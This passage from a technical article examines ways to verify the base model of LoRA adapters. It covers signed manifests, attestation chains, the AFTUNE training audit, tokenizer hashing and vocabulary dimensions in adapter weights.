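The same design would suit adapters. A manifest could list the digests of the adapter and all the base's files, and software could refuse to combine the adapter with any other base. That would catch someone loading a Llama 3 adapter onto Llama 3.1, as long as the signer had listed the right base.

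Fogel and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme depends on the signer. It can't detect a malicious model that the producer signed at the source, a compromise of the signing system, or changes to the model after the check. It also misses honest mistakes. If EleutherAI had signed the faulty Pythia files, the signature would have been valid. A trainer who loaded the wrong folder could sign a false statement about the base in good faith. A signature proves who made a claim and makes it hard to deny later, but it doesn't prove that the claim is true.

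### A proposed chain of signed records

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes separate signed records for a model's training data, weights, quantization, deployment and individual outputs. Each record contains the digest of the one before it, so a verifier can follow the chain from an output back to the training data.

The quantization record is the most relevant to verifying a base. It contains digests of the full-precision weights, the quantized file and the conversion program, along with the program's name. For each layer, it also gives the largest difference and the mean squared difference between the two sets of weights. Anyone who has both models can recompute these numbers, so they don't have to rely on the signature alone.

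Sharif mentions fine-tuning as an optional stage in a model's lifecycle but defines no record for it. The record for a model's weights refers to the training data and has no field for the starting weights. Someone could adapt the quantization record to list the digests of the base and the adapter. But a verifier can't recompute an adapter from the base alone, so this record would be another signed claim.

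The proposal is also far from being a standard. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Sharif, its only author, submitted version 00 on March 31, 2026, and the draft expires on October 2, 2026. Like other Internet-Drafts, it carries a notice that people should cite it only as work in progress.

### Rechecking the training run

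*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AFTUNE, a system that lets an outsider check the training itself. In the paper's scenario, a customer pays a cloud company to fine-tune one of the company's private models. The customer supplies the data and the training settings but never sees the weights, so the company could save money by starting from a cheaper model without the customer being able to tell.

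Training proceeds in steps. If θ*ₜ* stands for the weights after *t* steps, then

θ*ₜ*₊₁ = Update(θ*ₜ*, data*ₜ*, settings)

The company saves the model's state at regular intervals during training and sends digests of the saved states to the customer. If the company later changes a saved state, it will no longer match its digest. An auditor can check any part of the run by repeating it.

Repeating a step for the entire model takes a lot of memory, so AFTUNE divides the run into a grid of layers and steps. In the default setup, each cell covers four layers and eight steps. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, and a run on 2,048 examples in batches of 16 takes 128 steps. The grid is therefore 8 by 16, with 128 cells. The company records only what crosses the edges of the cells:

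- the weights, and any running averages that the training method keeps, at the first and last step of a cell
- the activations, which pass forward from one group of layers to the next, at every step
- the gradients, the training signals that pass backward, at every step

The audit takes place in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that even the machine's owner can't read or alter. The environment also lets the customer verify which program it is running. The customer chooses some cells, and the program loads the saved data for each and checks it against the digests. It then repeats the training for those layers and steps and reports whether the results match. The private weights never leave the protected area.

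The program allows small deviations because different hardware rounds differently, which is also why Li couldn't reproduce Pythia exactly. Jin and colleagues looked for the smallest changes to the weights that would plant a hidden behaviour, and these were orders of magnitude larger than the rounding errors in repeated training.

Each cell takes its inputs from its neighbours, so the checks form a chain that leads back to the customer's data and the original base. The company must publish a digest of that base before it agrees to any contract. The protected area holds only a few layers at a time, so the digest must allow checks on parts of the model, as tensor digests do.

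#### How many cells to check

If the company tampers with *k* of *N* cells and the customer checks *n* at random, the chance of catching it is

*P* = 1 − C(*N* − *k*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*)

where C(*N*, *n*) is the number of ways to choose *n* cells from *N*. The fraction is the share of those choices that miss every tampered cell. If 100 of 1,000 cells are false, checking only ten gives a 65 per cent chance of finding one. The customer has to choose after the company has sent its digests, since otherwise the company could tamper only with cells that nobody will check.

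Jin and colleagues calculated the odds for different kinds of cheating on Llama-3.1-8B. In this table, cells cover four layers and eight steps, and the customer picks them at random:

| What the company does | Cells checked | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Skips half the training steps | 5% | 99.3% |
| Replaces all layers at one step | 20% | 87.3% |
| Replaces three quarters of the layers at one step | 20% | 79.6% |
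| Alters 10% of the weights at one step | 50% | 50.0% |

A customer who suspects a wrong base can target specific cells instead of choosing them at random. If the company starts from a different model but submits the digest of the promised one, every cell that covers the first steps is false, and checking any one of them exposes the switch. To catch a switch later in the run, Jin and colleagues suggest checking one group of layers at each step, which takes 16 cells in the 8-by-16 grid. Small changes to a few layers are much harder to find unless the customer checks everything.

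#### What it costs

These measurements are for 2,048 training examples with the default grid. The LoRA runs used rank 64 and trained adapters only for the query and value matrices.

| Model and method | Normal training | With AFTUNE | Extra time | Saved data | Time to check one cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, full fine-tuning | 62.8 s | 76.1 s | 21% | 146 GB | 48 s |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | 45.1 s | 52.5 s | 16% | 115 GB | 34 s |
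| Qwen3-14B, full fine-tuning | 114.9 s | 134.9 s | 17% | 206 GB | 78 s |
| Qwen3-14B, LoRA | 79.7 s | 90.1 s | 13% | 151 GB | 41 s |

Recording the training run adds a modest amount of time but requires much more storage. The Llama adapter in this test would take up about 55 MB at two bytes per weight, while its training record takes up 115 GB. Most of the record is activations and gradients, which grow with the number of steps, so a run on 100,000 examples would need about 5.6 TB. Training the smaller run took less than a minute, but checking all 128 of its cells would take about 73 minutes on one machine. Several machines can share the work.

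The alternatives add even more overhead. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a computation was correct without revealing the weights, but Jin and colleagues cite an overhead of up to 15 minutes to produce a single token with a 13-billion-parameter model. When they trained a small image model entirely inside the protected area, it took 31 times as long as normal training, and the language models didn't fit in the area's 16 GB of memory.

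#### Use with public adapters

AFTUNE provides much stronger evidence of ancestry than a signature, but only for runs recorded at the time, so it can't cover the thousands of adapters already on the Hub. It also relies on the protected hardware being secure and on the published digest belonging to the model the company names.

An adapter to an open model such as Llama would be easier to audit in one respect, because the auditor can download the base and repeat the steps on an ordinary computer. But the auditor would need the training data, which many publishers keep private. The publisher of a public adapter also has more freedom to construct a misleading record, because it chooses the data alone, whereas the customer chooses it in Jin and colleagues' scenario.

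Ordinary LoRA training starts with the matrix *B* at zero, and an auditor should confirm this in the training record. Otherwise, a publisher could load a finished Llama 3 adapter onto Llama 3.1 and then record a few genuine but negligible training steps.

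## Comparing tokenizer files

Few public adapters come with a record of their training, but many include tokenizer files because fine-tuning software often saves the tokenizer along with the adapter matrices. The saved tokenizer is normally a copy of the one used by the model that the trainer loaded. If an adapter's listed base is Llama 3.1 but its folder contains Llama 2's tokenizer, the listing is probably wrong.

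### What the files hold

Text goes through several stages before it becomes token IDs, and tokenizer.json describes all of them. *Recent Releases of tokenizers*, ecosyste.ms' collection of release notes for Hugging Face's tokenizer library, includes an example that lists the parts for BERT, an older Google language model. The table adds examples from other tokenizers.

| Part | What it does | Example |
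|---|---|---|
| Normalizer | rewrites the text | BERT's turns capitals into lowercase letters |
| Pre-tokenizer | cuts the text into chunks, which the next stages treat separately | Llama 3's cuts 12345 into 123 and 45 |
| Merge rules | join short pieces into longer ones | "s" and "h" become "sh" |
| Vocabulary | gives each piece its ID | "cat" has ID 1 |
| Added tokens | define special tokens, which software never splits | BERT's padding token has ID 0 |
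| Post-processor | puts special tokens around the text | BERT's adds ID 101 at the start and 102 at the end |

The pre-tokenizer is usually a search pattern. A copy of Llama 3's pattern in `llama.cpp-prismml/src/llama-vocab.cpp` allows at most three digits in a chunk.

Merge rules come from byte-pair encoding, the method behind most current tokenizers. It starts from single characters and repeatedly joins the most frequent pair of neighbours into a new piece. Churchill and Skiena (2026), in *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages*, illustrate it with the text "she shakes shoes". The method joins "s" and "h", then a space and "sh", then "e" and "s", which reduces the text from 16 pieces to nine.

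A tokenizer applies these rules to new text in the same order. If the rule merging "h" and "e" came before the rule merging "s" and "h", "she" would become "s" and "he" instead of "sh" and "e". Two tokenizers can therefore have identical vocabularies and still give the model different IDs for the same text.

The chat template specifies how to turn a conversation into a single text, with special tokens that mark who is speaking. It is usually in tokenizer_config.json. Hugging Face's *Tokenization in Transformers v5* explains that the underlying tokenizer library doesn't handle user or assistant roles, and a separate layer of software applies the template. Editing the template doesn't change any token's ID.

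OpenAI's tiktoken format, which Meta also uses for Llama 3, contains only the pieces and their IDs. The special tokens and the splitting pattern have to come from elsewhere, according to the documentation of another tokenizer library (docs.rs, *kitoken 0.11.0*), so a digest of a tiktoken file doesn't cover them.

### How wrong IDs go unnoticed

Suppose a base model has a vocabulary of four tokens, and someone's copy of the tokenizer has two of them swapped:

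| ID | Base's tokenizer | Changed tokenizer | Row in the base's embedding matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | the | the | learned for "the" |
| 1 | cat | dog | learned for "cat" |
| 2 | dog | cat | learned for "dog" |
| 3 | chased | chased | learned for "chased" |

The base's tokenizer turns "the cat chased the dog" into 0, 1, 3, 0, 2. The changed tokenizer produces 0, 2, 3, 0, 1, so the model looks up the rows for "the dog chased the cat". Every lookup succeeds, because only an ID of 4 or more would cause an error.

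The model's output uses the same numbering, which can hide the fault. If someone asks which animal did the chasing, the model answers with ID 2, meaning "dog", and the changed tokenizer prints "cat", which happens to be correct. With a larger vocabulary and the same swap, the model would answer "woof" when asked what sound a cat makes.

Two unrelated tokenizers assign different IDs to nearly every token, so a model run with the wrong one produces nonsense that any user would notice. A few changed IDs are easier to miss. If the trainer used the changed tokenizer throughout, the adapter needs that tokenizer rather than the base model's.

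### Hashing the files

Aharon and colleagues hash any tokenizer files that come with an adapter and compare each digest with that of the base model's matching file.

If the digests of the two tokenizer.json files match, the files assign the same token IDs. A match is good evidence that the fine-tuned model is compatible with the base model's tokenizer, although the publisher may have trained with another tokenizer and uploaded this one. It is weak evidence that the model was fine-tuned from that base, since anyone can copy the file and many models can share it.

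If the digests differ, the files might differ by one space or by their entire vocabularies, so the verifier has to look inside.

If the adapter has no tokenizer files, the check provides no evidence about the base. The trainer probably used the base's tokenizer unchanged and saw no reason to upload it, but that is equally likely whether the base was Llama 3 or Llama 3.1. Verifiers should record this result separately from a match. Aharon and colleagues rate adapters "ok" or "warn" but don't explain whether "ok" includes adapters with no tokenizer files.

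### Harmless mismatches

Many mismatches come from the software that saved the file. For example, a merge rule can be written as one string, "a b", or as a pair, ["a","b"]. docs.rs' *oxibonsai-tokenizer 0.1.4* describes a program that reads both. The single string is ambiguous when a piece contains a space, and version 0.20.0 of Hugging Face's library includes a fix for that problem.

The new spelling, which writes each merge rule as a pair instead of a single string, makes a tokenizer file much larger. NousResearch's tokenizer.json for Llama 3.1 is 9.09 MB, while the one in PriyanshiD's *DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-tokenizer*, for a Llama derivative, is 17.2 MB. In the library's usual layout, a pair takes four lines and uses 29 more bytes than a single string. Llama 3 has about 280,000 merge rules, so the new spelling adds about 8.1 MB, the entire difference between the two files. Someone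 comparing only file sizes might think the derivative had twice the vocabulary.

Library updates also add and rename settings. In *After loading my custom model*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, a programmer reports an "unsupported tokenizer" error from a fine-tuned Mistral model. The model's tokenizer_config.json contains the class name "TokenizersBackend", which comes from a recent version of Hugging Face's software. This name changes the file's digest but leaves the token IDs unchanged.

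Some small differences do matter, though. The ignore_merges setting determines whether the tokenizer looks for a whole chunk in the vocabulary before it tries the merge rules, according to Hugging Face's *Tokenizers documentation*. Llama 3 relies on this setting, but the library only began saving it in version 0.19.1, as listed in the release notes that ecosyste.ms collects. A file saved with the previous version could therefore lack that one line, and a tokenizer loaded from it could split some words differently.

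Trainers often make deliberate changes too. They edit the chat template to suit their data, which affects how the model behaves in conversation but is not evidence of which base it came from. They also add a padding token, which fills short examples so that all examples in a batch have the same length. If the new token's ID is beyond the end of the base's vocabulary, the embedding matrix needs an extra row.

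The base's own files can also change. Protect AI's *deepseek-ai / DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B* (2025), a security company's scan record, lists three updates to that model's tokenizer_config.json after its release. An adapter trained in the first days after release could include an unaltered copy of the original file that doesn't match the current one, so here too the verifier needs the exact revision.

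### Comparing the contents

The remedy is to read both files with the same software and compare what they contain. The most important part is the map from tokens to IDs. If *M*_b is the base's map and *M*_d the derivative's, every token falls into one of these groups:

| Group | Condition | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | in both maps, *M*_b(*t*) = *M*_d(*t*) | the model looks up the right row |
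| Conflict | in both maps, *M*_b(*t*) ≠ *M*_d(*t*) | the model looks up a wrong row |
| Addition | only in *M*_d | the base has no row for this token, or had another name for it |
| Removal | only in *M*_b | the derivative can't produce this token, or has renamed it |

The verifier also compares the splitting pattern, the normalizer, the special tokens and the merge rules. It converts the merge rules to a single format first, then compares them in order. To get a hash that stays the same when the tokenizer is re-saved, the verifier can write the token-to-ID map sorted by ID, add the other parts in a fixed layout, and hash the result.

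The Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 tokenizers make a good test case. Both have 128,256 entries, with the same 128,000 ordinary tokens and the same merge rules. They differ in their 256 special tokens, most of which are numbered placeholders. For Llama 3.1, Meta turned three placeholders into tokens for padding, for the end of a message that calls a tool, and for Python code, and moved most of the remaining placeholders to other IDs.

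The two tokenizer.json files therefore have different digests. Their maps conflict on about 250 entries, all of them placeholders that ordinary text never uses. If a Llama 3 adapter included its tokenizer files, the names of the special tokens would be a clue to the right base. But either tokenizer would give the adapter the same IDs for almost anything a user types.

### Encoding a fixed text

A verifier can also ignore the files and test what the tokenizer does. llama.cpp, a popular program for running language models on ordinary computers, recognizes tokenizers this way when it converts a model to its own file format. It needs to know which splitting rules to apply, and the names in the configuration files aren't reliable enough. Debian's *convert_hf_to_gguf_update.py*, a copy of the script that maintains the list of known tokenizers, contains the procedure:

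1. Encode a fixed test text with the model's tokenizer.
2. Write the resulting token IDs as a list, such as "[0, 1, 3, 0, 2]".
3. Compute the SHA-256 digest of that list.
4. Look up the digest in a table of known tokenizers, and stop with an error if it isn't there.

The developers chose a sample that exposes differences in how tokenizers split text. It contains runs of spaces and line breaks, emojis, English contractions, and fragments of Khmer, Chinese and Bulgarian. It also includes the digit 3 repeated from one to eight times, which a tokenizer might split into single digits or into groups of three. The spelling of the merge rules and the layout of the file do not affect the result.

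This works well enough that llama.cpp's developers still depend on it. In a later version, Debian's *pre-tokenizer-hashes.yml* automatically checks the digests whenever someone changes the conversion scripts. But the developers are cautious in the script's comments. They write that the digest "would (hopefully)" identify the splitting rules, and they ask why one GLM model has two digests.

The procedure checks only a small part of the tokenizer's vocabulary. The text is a few hundred characters long, so it can use only a few hundred of Llama 3's 128,256 token IDs. Swapping two tokens that don't appear in it wouldn't change the digest. A verifier should also compare the full token-to-ID maps, or encode a much longer text.

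Two programs may also get different token IDs from the same tokenizer file, so both sides of the comparison need the same program. For example, the Greek capital Σ has two lowercase forms, one used only at the ends of words. Hugging Face's library always chooses the same form, while kitoken chooses by context, according to docs.rs.

llama.cpp's script also skips SentencePiece tokenizers such as Llama 2's, although a verifier could apply the same four steps to them.

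### Unrelated models with the same tokenizer

llama.cpp's table has an entry for Llama 3 and another for Llama 4, but none for Llama 3.1. People convert Llama 3.1 with this program all the time, so its tokenizer must produce the Llama 3 digest. Models of different sizes often share a tokenizer too. A comment in the script notes that the entry for Viking-7B also covers the 13B and 33B models. (This isn't a rule: the four Falcon-H1 models in the list, from 0.5 to 34 billion weights, have four different tokenizers.)

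Models from different developers can also share a tokenizer. In *TinyLlama*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2024) at the Singapore University of Technology and Design used the architecture and 32,000-entry tokenizer of Meta's Llama 2, but trained their model's 1.1 billion weights from scratch on about three trillion tokens of text and code. An unmodified copy of Llama 2's tokenizer would pass any of the checks above, so someone who took the match as proof of ancestry would wrongly conclude that TinyLlama descends from Llama 2.

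Checking the matrix dimensions would correct this mistake, since TinyLlama's hidden size is 2,048 and that of the smallest Llama 2 is 4,096. But Zhang and colleagues found faults in their learning-rate schedule and data loading, and trained a second version, TinyLlama v1.1, from scratch. The changes they list concern the training, not the architecture. An adapter for the first version should therefore load onto v1.1 without an error and find the same token IDs, even though the two sets of weights are unrelated. These two versions are harder to tell apart than Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, and neither the tokenizer nor the dimensions can distinguish them.

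Partial overlap between vocabularies is even weaker evidence. Churchill and Skiena compared the vocabularies of ten models and found that those of GPT-3.5/4, OLMo 2 and Llama 3 form a cluster. The Allen Institute for AI and Meta had both built on OpenAI's public vocabulary, but each trained its own model.

### Descendants with a different tokenizer

A mismatch doesn't rule out ancestry either. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, fine-tuned several open models on text generated by its reasoning model R1. It names the base of each one, such as Llama-3.1-8B for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and notes that it slightly changed their configurations and tokenizers. Their tokenizer files would therefore not match those of their documented bases.

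The change can be large enough for the functional test to detect. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B comes from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, but it needed a separate entry in llama.cpp's table, which Nguyen (2025) added in *llama : add support for Deepseek-R1-Qwen distill model*. The reason may be a different special token at the start of the text, since a single extra ID changes the digest. DeepSeek's Llama-based models have no separate entry, so they presumably still produce Llama 3's digest.

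Other changes extend the vocabulary. Churchill and Skiena added tokens to Llama 3.2 1B for characters that it previously split into several pieces, mostly from scripts that are rare in its training data. They calculated each new token's embedding from existing embeddings and left the model's weights unchanged. For 12 languages, the model's final internal states were often similar before and after the change.

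It is also possible to replace the whole tokenizer. Minixhofer, Ponti and Vulić (2024), in *Zero-Shot Tokenizer Transfer*, treated this as a problem of finding embeddings, because only the embedding matrices depend directly on the vocabulary. A simple method splits each new token with the old tokenizer and averages the old embeddings of its pieces. They instead trained a second neural network, called a hypernetwork, to combine the pieces:

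1. Generate a random tokenizer from a sample of text.
2. Let the hypernetwork predict an embedding for every token in it.
3. Insert these embeddings into the language model and measure how well it predicts the text.
4. Adjust the hypernetwork to reduce the error, without changing the language model's other weights.

After this training, the hypernetwork can produce embeddings for a tokenizer it has never processed. Minixhofer and colleagues gave Mistral-7B a tokenizer that needs about 10 per cent fewer tokens for code, and the model's success at writing working code stayed within about 3 per cent of the original. A hypernetwork trained for Mistral-7B also worked for its fine-tune Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1.

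They also tested XLM-R, a multilingual model, by replacing its tokenizer with a separate one for each of 13 languages and reusing adapters trained for the original model. Average accuracy on a test of whether one sentence follows from another fell from 72.6 to 71.2 per cent, compared with 68.4 per cent for the averaging method. So a tokenizer mismatch doesn't prove that an adapter is useless on a given base, because someone may have adjusted the embeddings to the new tokenizer.

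If a publisher replaces a model's tokenizer and changes only the embedding and output layers, the model fails every tokenizer comparison with its base because the vocabulary, merge rules and most token IDs are new. The remaining weights are unchanged, so their tensor digests match the base's exactly if the publisher saves them in the original number format.

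## Checking vocabulary dimensions in adapter weights

A model's vocabulary size also shows in its weights, because the input embedding and output layer have one row per token ID. If an adapter changes either layer, one of its matrices has a dimension equal to the number of rows in that layer of the model the trainer loaded. A verifier can compare this number with the base's vocabulary size even if the publisher uploaded no tokenizer files.

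Aharon and colleagues include a comparison of this kind in their audit. A slightly fuller version works as follows:

1. Read vocab_size from the base's config.json.
2. Read target_modules and modules_to_save from the adapter's configuration. The first names the layers that have low-rank matrices, and the second names the layers that the trainer retrained in full.
3. If embed_tokens or lm_head is in either list, read the shapes of its matrices from the header of the adapter's weights file and compare the token dimension with vocab_size.
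4. Otherwise, report "not applicable".

A safetensors header lists the name, number format and shape of every matrix in the file, so the third step doesn't require loading any weights.

The usual result is "not applicable", so it must stay separate from "passed". According to Hugging Face's LoRA documentation, its PEFT adapter library by default adds matrices only to the query and value layers, which have no vocabulary dimension.

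Aharon and colleagues rate Blackroot's Llama 3 adapter "ok" for Llama 3.1, probably because there was nothing for the tokenizer check to examine. The repository has no tokenizer files, and the adapter's file size makes it almost certain that the weights have no vocabulary dimension. The whole file is 671 MB, which is the size of an adapter for all 224 attention and feed-forward matrices at rank 64 and four bytes per weight, or at rank 128 and two bytes. Matrices for the output layer would add another 34 MB.

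### The shapes of *A* and *B*

Take a base with a vocabulary of 128,256 and a hidden size of 4,096, as in Llama 3.1 8B, and an adapter of rank 16. The shapes, written as rows × columns, are:

| Layer | Base matrix | *A* | *B* | Where the vocabulary size appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lm_head | 128,256 × 4,096 | 16 × 4,096 | 128,256 × 16 | rows of *B* |
| embed_tokens | 128,256 × 4,096 | 16 × 128,256 | 4,096 × 16 | columns of *A* |
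| q_proj (attention queries) | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16 × 4,096 | 4,096 × 16 | nowhere |

The output layer, lm_head, is an ordinary linear layer with 4,096 inputs and 128,256 outputs. For such layers, *A* reduces the input to 16 numbers and *B* expands them to the output size, as in NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_automodel.components._peft.lora*.

The embedding maps in the other direction, from one of 128,256 token IDs to 4,096 numbers, so *A* has a column for each token. A copy of Microsoft's original LoRA code from the chip company Cerebras transposes *A*, looks up the token's row of 16 numbers, and multiplies that row by the transpose of *B* to get 4,096 numbers. PEFT uses the same orientation and names the matrices lora_embedding_A and lora_embedding_B.

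A program that always reads the rows of *B* would find 4,096 for embed_tokens and report a mismatch for a valid adapter. It would also find 4,096 for q_proj, where the number is unrelated to the vocabulary.

The rank, here 16, can vary from layer to layer and is not evidence of which base the trainer used.

If a layer is listed in `modules_to_save`, the adapter file contains its full 1.05 GB matrix instead of a pair of low-rank matrices totaling 4.2 MB, so an unexpectedly large file is a reason to look for a vocabulary-dependent layer.

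### Embeddings that the configuration doesn't list

The file can contain layers that are in neither of the configuration's two lists. In *Addition of lm_head and embed_tokens layers to the lora adapter*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, a programmer fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and found both layers in the saved adapter without having asked for them. According to a warning in the log, PEFT saved the embedding automatically because its size had changed during fine-tuning. The programmer wanted to leave these layers out because vLLM, a program for running language models, did not accept adapters that contained them. Other publishers who use such software have the same reason to leave out these layers, which are the only ones this check can examine.

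A verifier should therefore search the header for embed_tokens and lm_head whatever the configuration lists, and report "not applicable" only if neither is there.

PEFT also saves the embedding layer if it is in `target_modules`, according to Hugging Face's *PEFT documentation*. Low-rank training leaves the base matrix frozen, so the file should then contain a copy of the base's embedding alongside *A* and *B*. A verifier can compare the values in that copy with those of the claimed base, which is a much stricter test than counting rows.

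A third way to change an embedding is the trainable_token_indices setting, which updates only the rows for selected tokens and avoids storing the whole matrix. An adapter that changes six tokens stores six rows of 4,096 numbers, so neither dimension matches the vocabulary size. The token IDs in the configuration still give a lower limit on the number of rows in the base's embedding matrix. For example, an adapter that trains ID 128256 needs a base with at least 128,257 rows, because numbering starts at zero, and the published Llama 3.1 has only 128,256.

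### Which bases the check can tell apart

An adapter loads onto a base model if its layer names and matrix shapes match those of the base. This table compares four pairs of models using their config.json files.

| Bases | Vocabulary sizes | Would an adapter for the attention and feed-forward layers load on both? | Can the vocabulary check tell them apart? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B | 128,256 and 128,256 | yes | no |
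| Mistral 7B v0.1 and v0.2 | 32,000 and 32,000 | yes | no |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 and v0.3 | 32,000 and 32,768 | yes | only if the adapter includes embed_tokens or lm_head |
| Mistral 7B (any version) and Llama 3.1 8B | 32,000 or 32,768, and 128,256 | yes | only if the adapter includes embed_tokens or lm_head |

Successive versions of a model often have the same dimensions because developers change the training or the settings instead. Mistral AI's *mistralai-Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0-2* lists three changes from v0.1 to v0.2: a longer context window, a different constant for encoding token positions, and the removal of a rule that limited attention to nearby text. None of these changes the shape of a matrix. The page names v0.2 as the base of the Instruct model in one sentence and v0.1 in another, and comparing dimensions can't show which is right.

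Mistral AI's *Model Card for Mistral-7B-v0.3* describes v0.3 as v0.2 with a vocabulary extended to 32,768. An adapter's *B* matrix for lm_head therefore has 32,000 rows if the adapter was trained on v0.2 and 32,768 if it was trained on v0.3. But an adapter for only the attention layers has the same shapes for both versions.

Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B come from different companies, yet all their inner dimensions are the same. Each has 32 layers, a hidden size of 4,096, a feed-forward width of 14,336, and 32 attention heads that share eight sets of keys and values. Hugging Face's software also gives the layers the same names. Every layer has these seven matrices:

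| Matrix | Shape in both models |
|---|---|
| q_proj, o_proj | 4,096 × 4,096 |
| k_proj, v_proj | 1,024 × 4,096 |
| gate_proj, up_proj | 14,336 × 4,096 |
| down_proj | 4,096 × 14,336 |

Multiplying out these shapes and adding the small normalization vectors gives 6,979,588,096 weights for each model, not counting the embedding and output layers. Those two layers depend on vocabulary size and together have about 1.05 billion weights in Llama and 0.26 billion in Mistral 7B v0.1, which is the only reason one model is called "8B" and the other "7B".

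An adapter trained on the inner layers of Mistral 7B should therefore load onto Llama 3.1 8B without an error, even though Mistral and Meta trained the models separately. For adapters like this, a successful load isn't even evidence of the right model family. Aharon and colleagues make a similar criticism of an earlier project that reused about 1,000 public adapters for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The project screened them only for wrong shapes and invalid numbers, which would not remove adapters trained on another version.

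Two models can have the same vocabulary size but use different tokens. Llama 2 and Mistral 7B v0.1 both have 32,000 entries, but their tokenizers differ. The smallest Llama 2 and Mistral also both have a hidden size of 4,096, so an adapter for the output layer alone would have the same shapes for either model. If the adapter also covers the feed-forward layers, its shapes do distinguish the two, because Llama 2's feed-forward width is different, at 11,008.

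### Added tokens

A mismatch also doesn't prove that the base is wrong, because people often extend a model's vocabulary when they fine-tune it. In *Proper way of saving/loading models for complex workflows*, another thread on Hugging Face's forum, a programmer fine-tunes ModernBERT-large after adding three tokens that mark the parts of a conversation and enlarging the embedding to fit them, then saves an adapter. Reloading the adapter fails because the saved embedding has 50,371 rows and the model in memory has 50,368.

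The three new tokens account for the entire difference. The adapter's configuration still names the original ModernBERT-large, so the software loaded that model with its original vocabulary. The configuration correctly identifies the model the adapter came from, but the adapter needs a modified copy of that model.

One reply suggests replacing the declared base with the path of the local folder. This might make the adapter load on the programmer's computer, but it would remove the only name other people could look up.

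This adapter also shows why a verifier should read the header. The programmer asked for rank-4 matrices on the linear layers, which would take only a few megabytes, but the file is 204 MB. The enlarged embedding accounts for about 197 MB of that at four bytes per weight. In ModernBERT this matrix is named tok_embeddings, so a search for "embed_tokens" would miss it. It is safer to look up the embedding's name in the base model, or to search for any dimension close to the base's vocabulary size.

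Llama users run into the same problem. In *Size Mismatch error for LLM checkpoint of PEFT model*, a user adds tokens for a new language to Llama 3.1 8B, resizes the embedding, and gets a size error when loading the result. The remedy in Hugging Face's documentation is to resize the base as it was resized before training, then load the adapter. A verifier can do this only if the publisher uploaded the extended tokenizer or recorded the number of added tokens.

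Models that use a single matrix for both the embedding and the output layer can cause another false alarm. The base's files may contain no separate lm_head while an adapter's files do, because PEFT trains the two layers separately by default. The verifier should check tie_word_embeddings in the base's configuration before treating the extra matrix as a sign of the wrong base.

### Padding and what training libraries check

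The embedding can also have more rows than the tokenizer has tokens. Graphics cards multiply matrices faster when the dimensions are multiples of certain numbers, so developers sometimes add unused rows. To pad *n* tokens to a multiple of *m*, they use

rows = *m* × ⌈*n*/*m*⌉

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Llama 3.1's 128,256 is already a multiple of 64. If a trainer adds one token and pads to the next multiple, the embedding grows to 128,320 rows, 64 more than before. The verifier should therefore compare the adapter with the number of rows in the base's embedding, not with the length of its tokenizer.

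Training libraries have to allow for padding as well. MosaicML's *Source code for composer.models.huggingface* (2022) contains the check that its training library, Composer, performs before it starts:

| Comparison | What Composer does |
|---|---|
| The tokenizer has more tokens than the model has rows | stops with an error, or enlarges the embedding if the user has allowed it |
| The tokenizer has fewer tokens than the model has rows | writes a note to the log and continues |
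| The numbers are equal | continues |

According to the note, developers sometimes deliberately set the vocabulary size to a multiple of 32 or 64. Composer's check prevents a crash during training, but it doesn't establish that the tokenizer belongs to the model. Someone could combine Llama 2's 32,000-entry tokenizer with Llama 3.1, and Composer would log the difference and continue.

Sample code in Hugging Face's LoRA documentation enlarges the embedding only if it is too small for the extended tokenizer, so any padding stays in place. The ModernBERT programmer's code instead sets the number of rows to the tokenizer's length. This could remove rows from a padded base, so even an adapter from the right base can have a smaller token dimension than expected.

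For an adapter said to belong to Llama 3.1 8B, a verifier might interpret the token dimension like this:

| Token dimension | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| 128,256 | Llama 3.1, or another model with the same vocabulary size | use other evidence to choose between them |
| 128,257 | one added token | look for it in the adapter's tokenizer files |
| 128,320 | added tokens and padding to a multiple of 64 | count the tokens in the tokenizer files |
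| 32,768 | another base, such as Mistral 7B v0.3 | compare the tokenizer with that model's |

Small differences in vocabulary size should be checked further, but a rule that accepts any larger vocabulary would be too lenient. Under that rule, an adapter for Mistral 7B v0.3 would pass as one for v0.2 with 768 added tokens. Mistral AI describes v0.3 as an extension of v0.2, so the row count alone can't distinguish the official version from a trainer's private extension. If the file includes the full embedding, the verifier can compare its values with those of both versions.

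## What an audit of public adapters caught and missed

Aharon and colleagues set out to measure how much Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct forgets when someone adds several public adapters to it in turn. While preparing the experiment, they audited six candidate adapters and excluded two as unfit. They later put those two back to measure the difference. Their results show how the checks perform on real files, including Blackroot's adapter for Llama 3.

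### The two required checks

An adapter had to pass two checks to enter the experiment. The first compares its declared base with the expected name, character by character. The second computes the delta norm, the overall size of the weight change:

*N* = √( Σ ‖*sBA*‖² )

The sum is over every matrix the adapter modifies, and ‖ ‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The delta norm must exceed 1.0.

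It makes sense to measure the product *sBA* because many different pairs of matrices produce the same change. For example, doubling every number in *B* and halving every number in *A* leaves *BA* unchanged. A verifier doesn't need to build the full product, since ‖*BA*‖² equals the sum of the diagonal entries of (*BᵀB*)(*AAᵀ*). At rank 16, *BᵀB* and *AAᵀ* are each 16 by 16.

The delta norm depends only on the adapter's files, so it is the same whether someone loads the adapter onto Llama 3 or Llama 3.1. It can reveal an adapter that does nothing, but it provides no evidence about the base.

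A threshold of 1.5 would have rejected one of the four adapters that Aharon and colleagues approved, although they write that any threshold from 0.1 to 1.5 would give the same decisions. Their table lists that adapter's norm as 1.07, just above the threshold they chose.

### The verdicts

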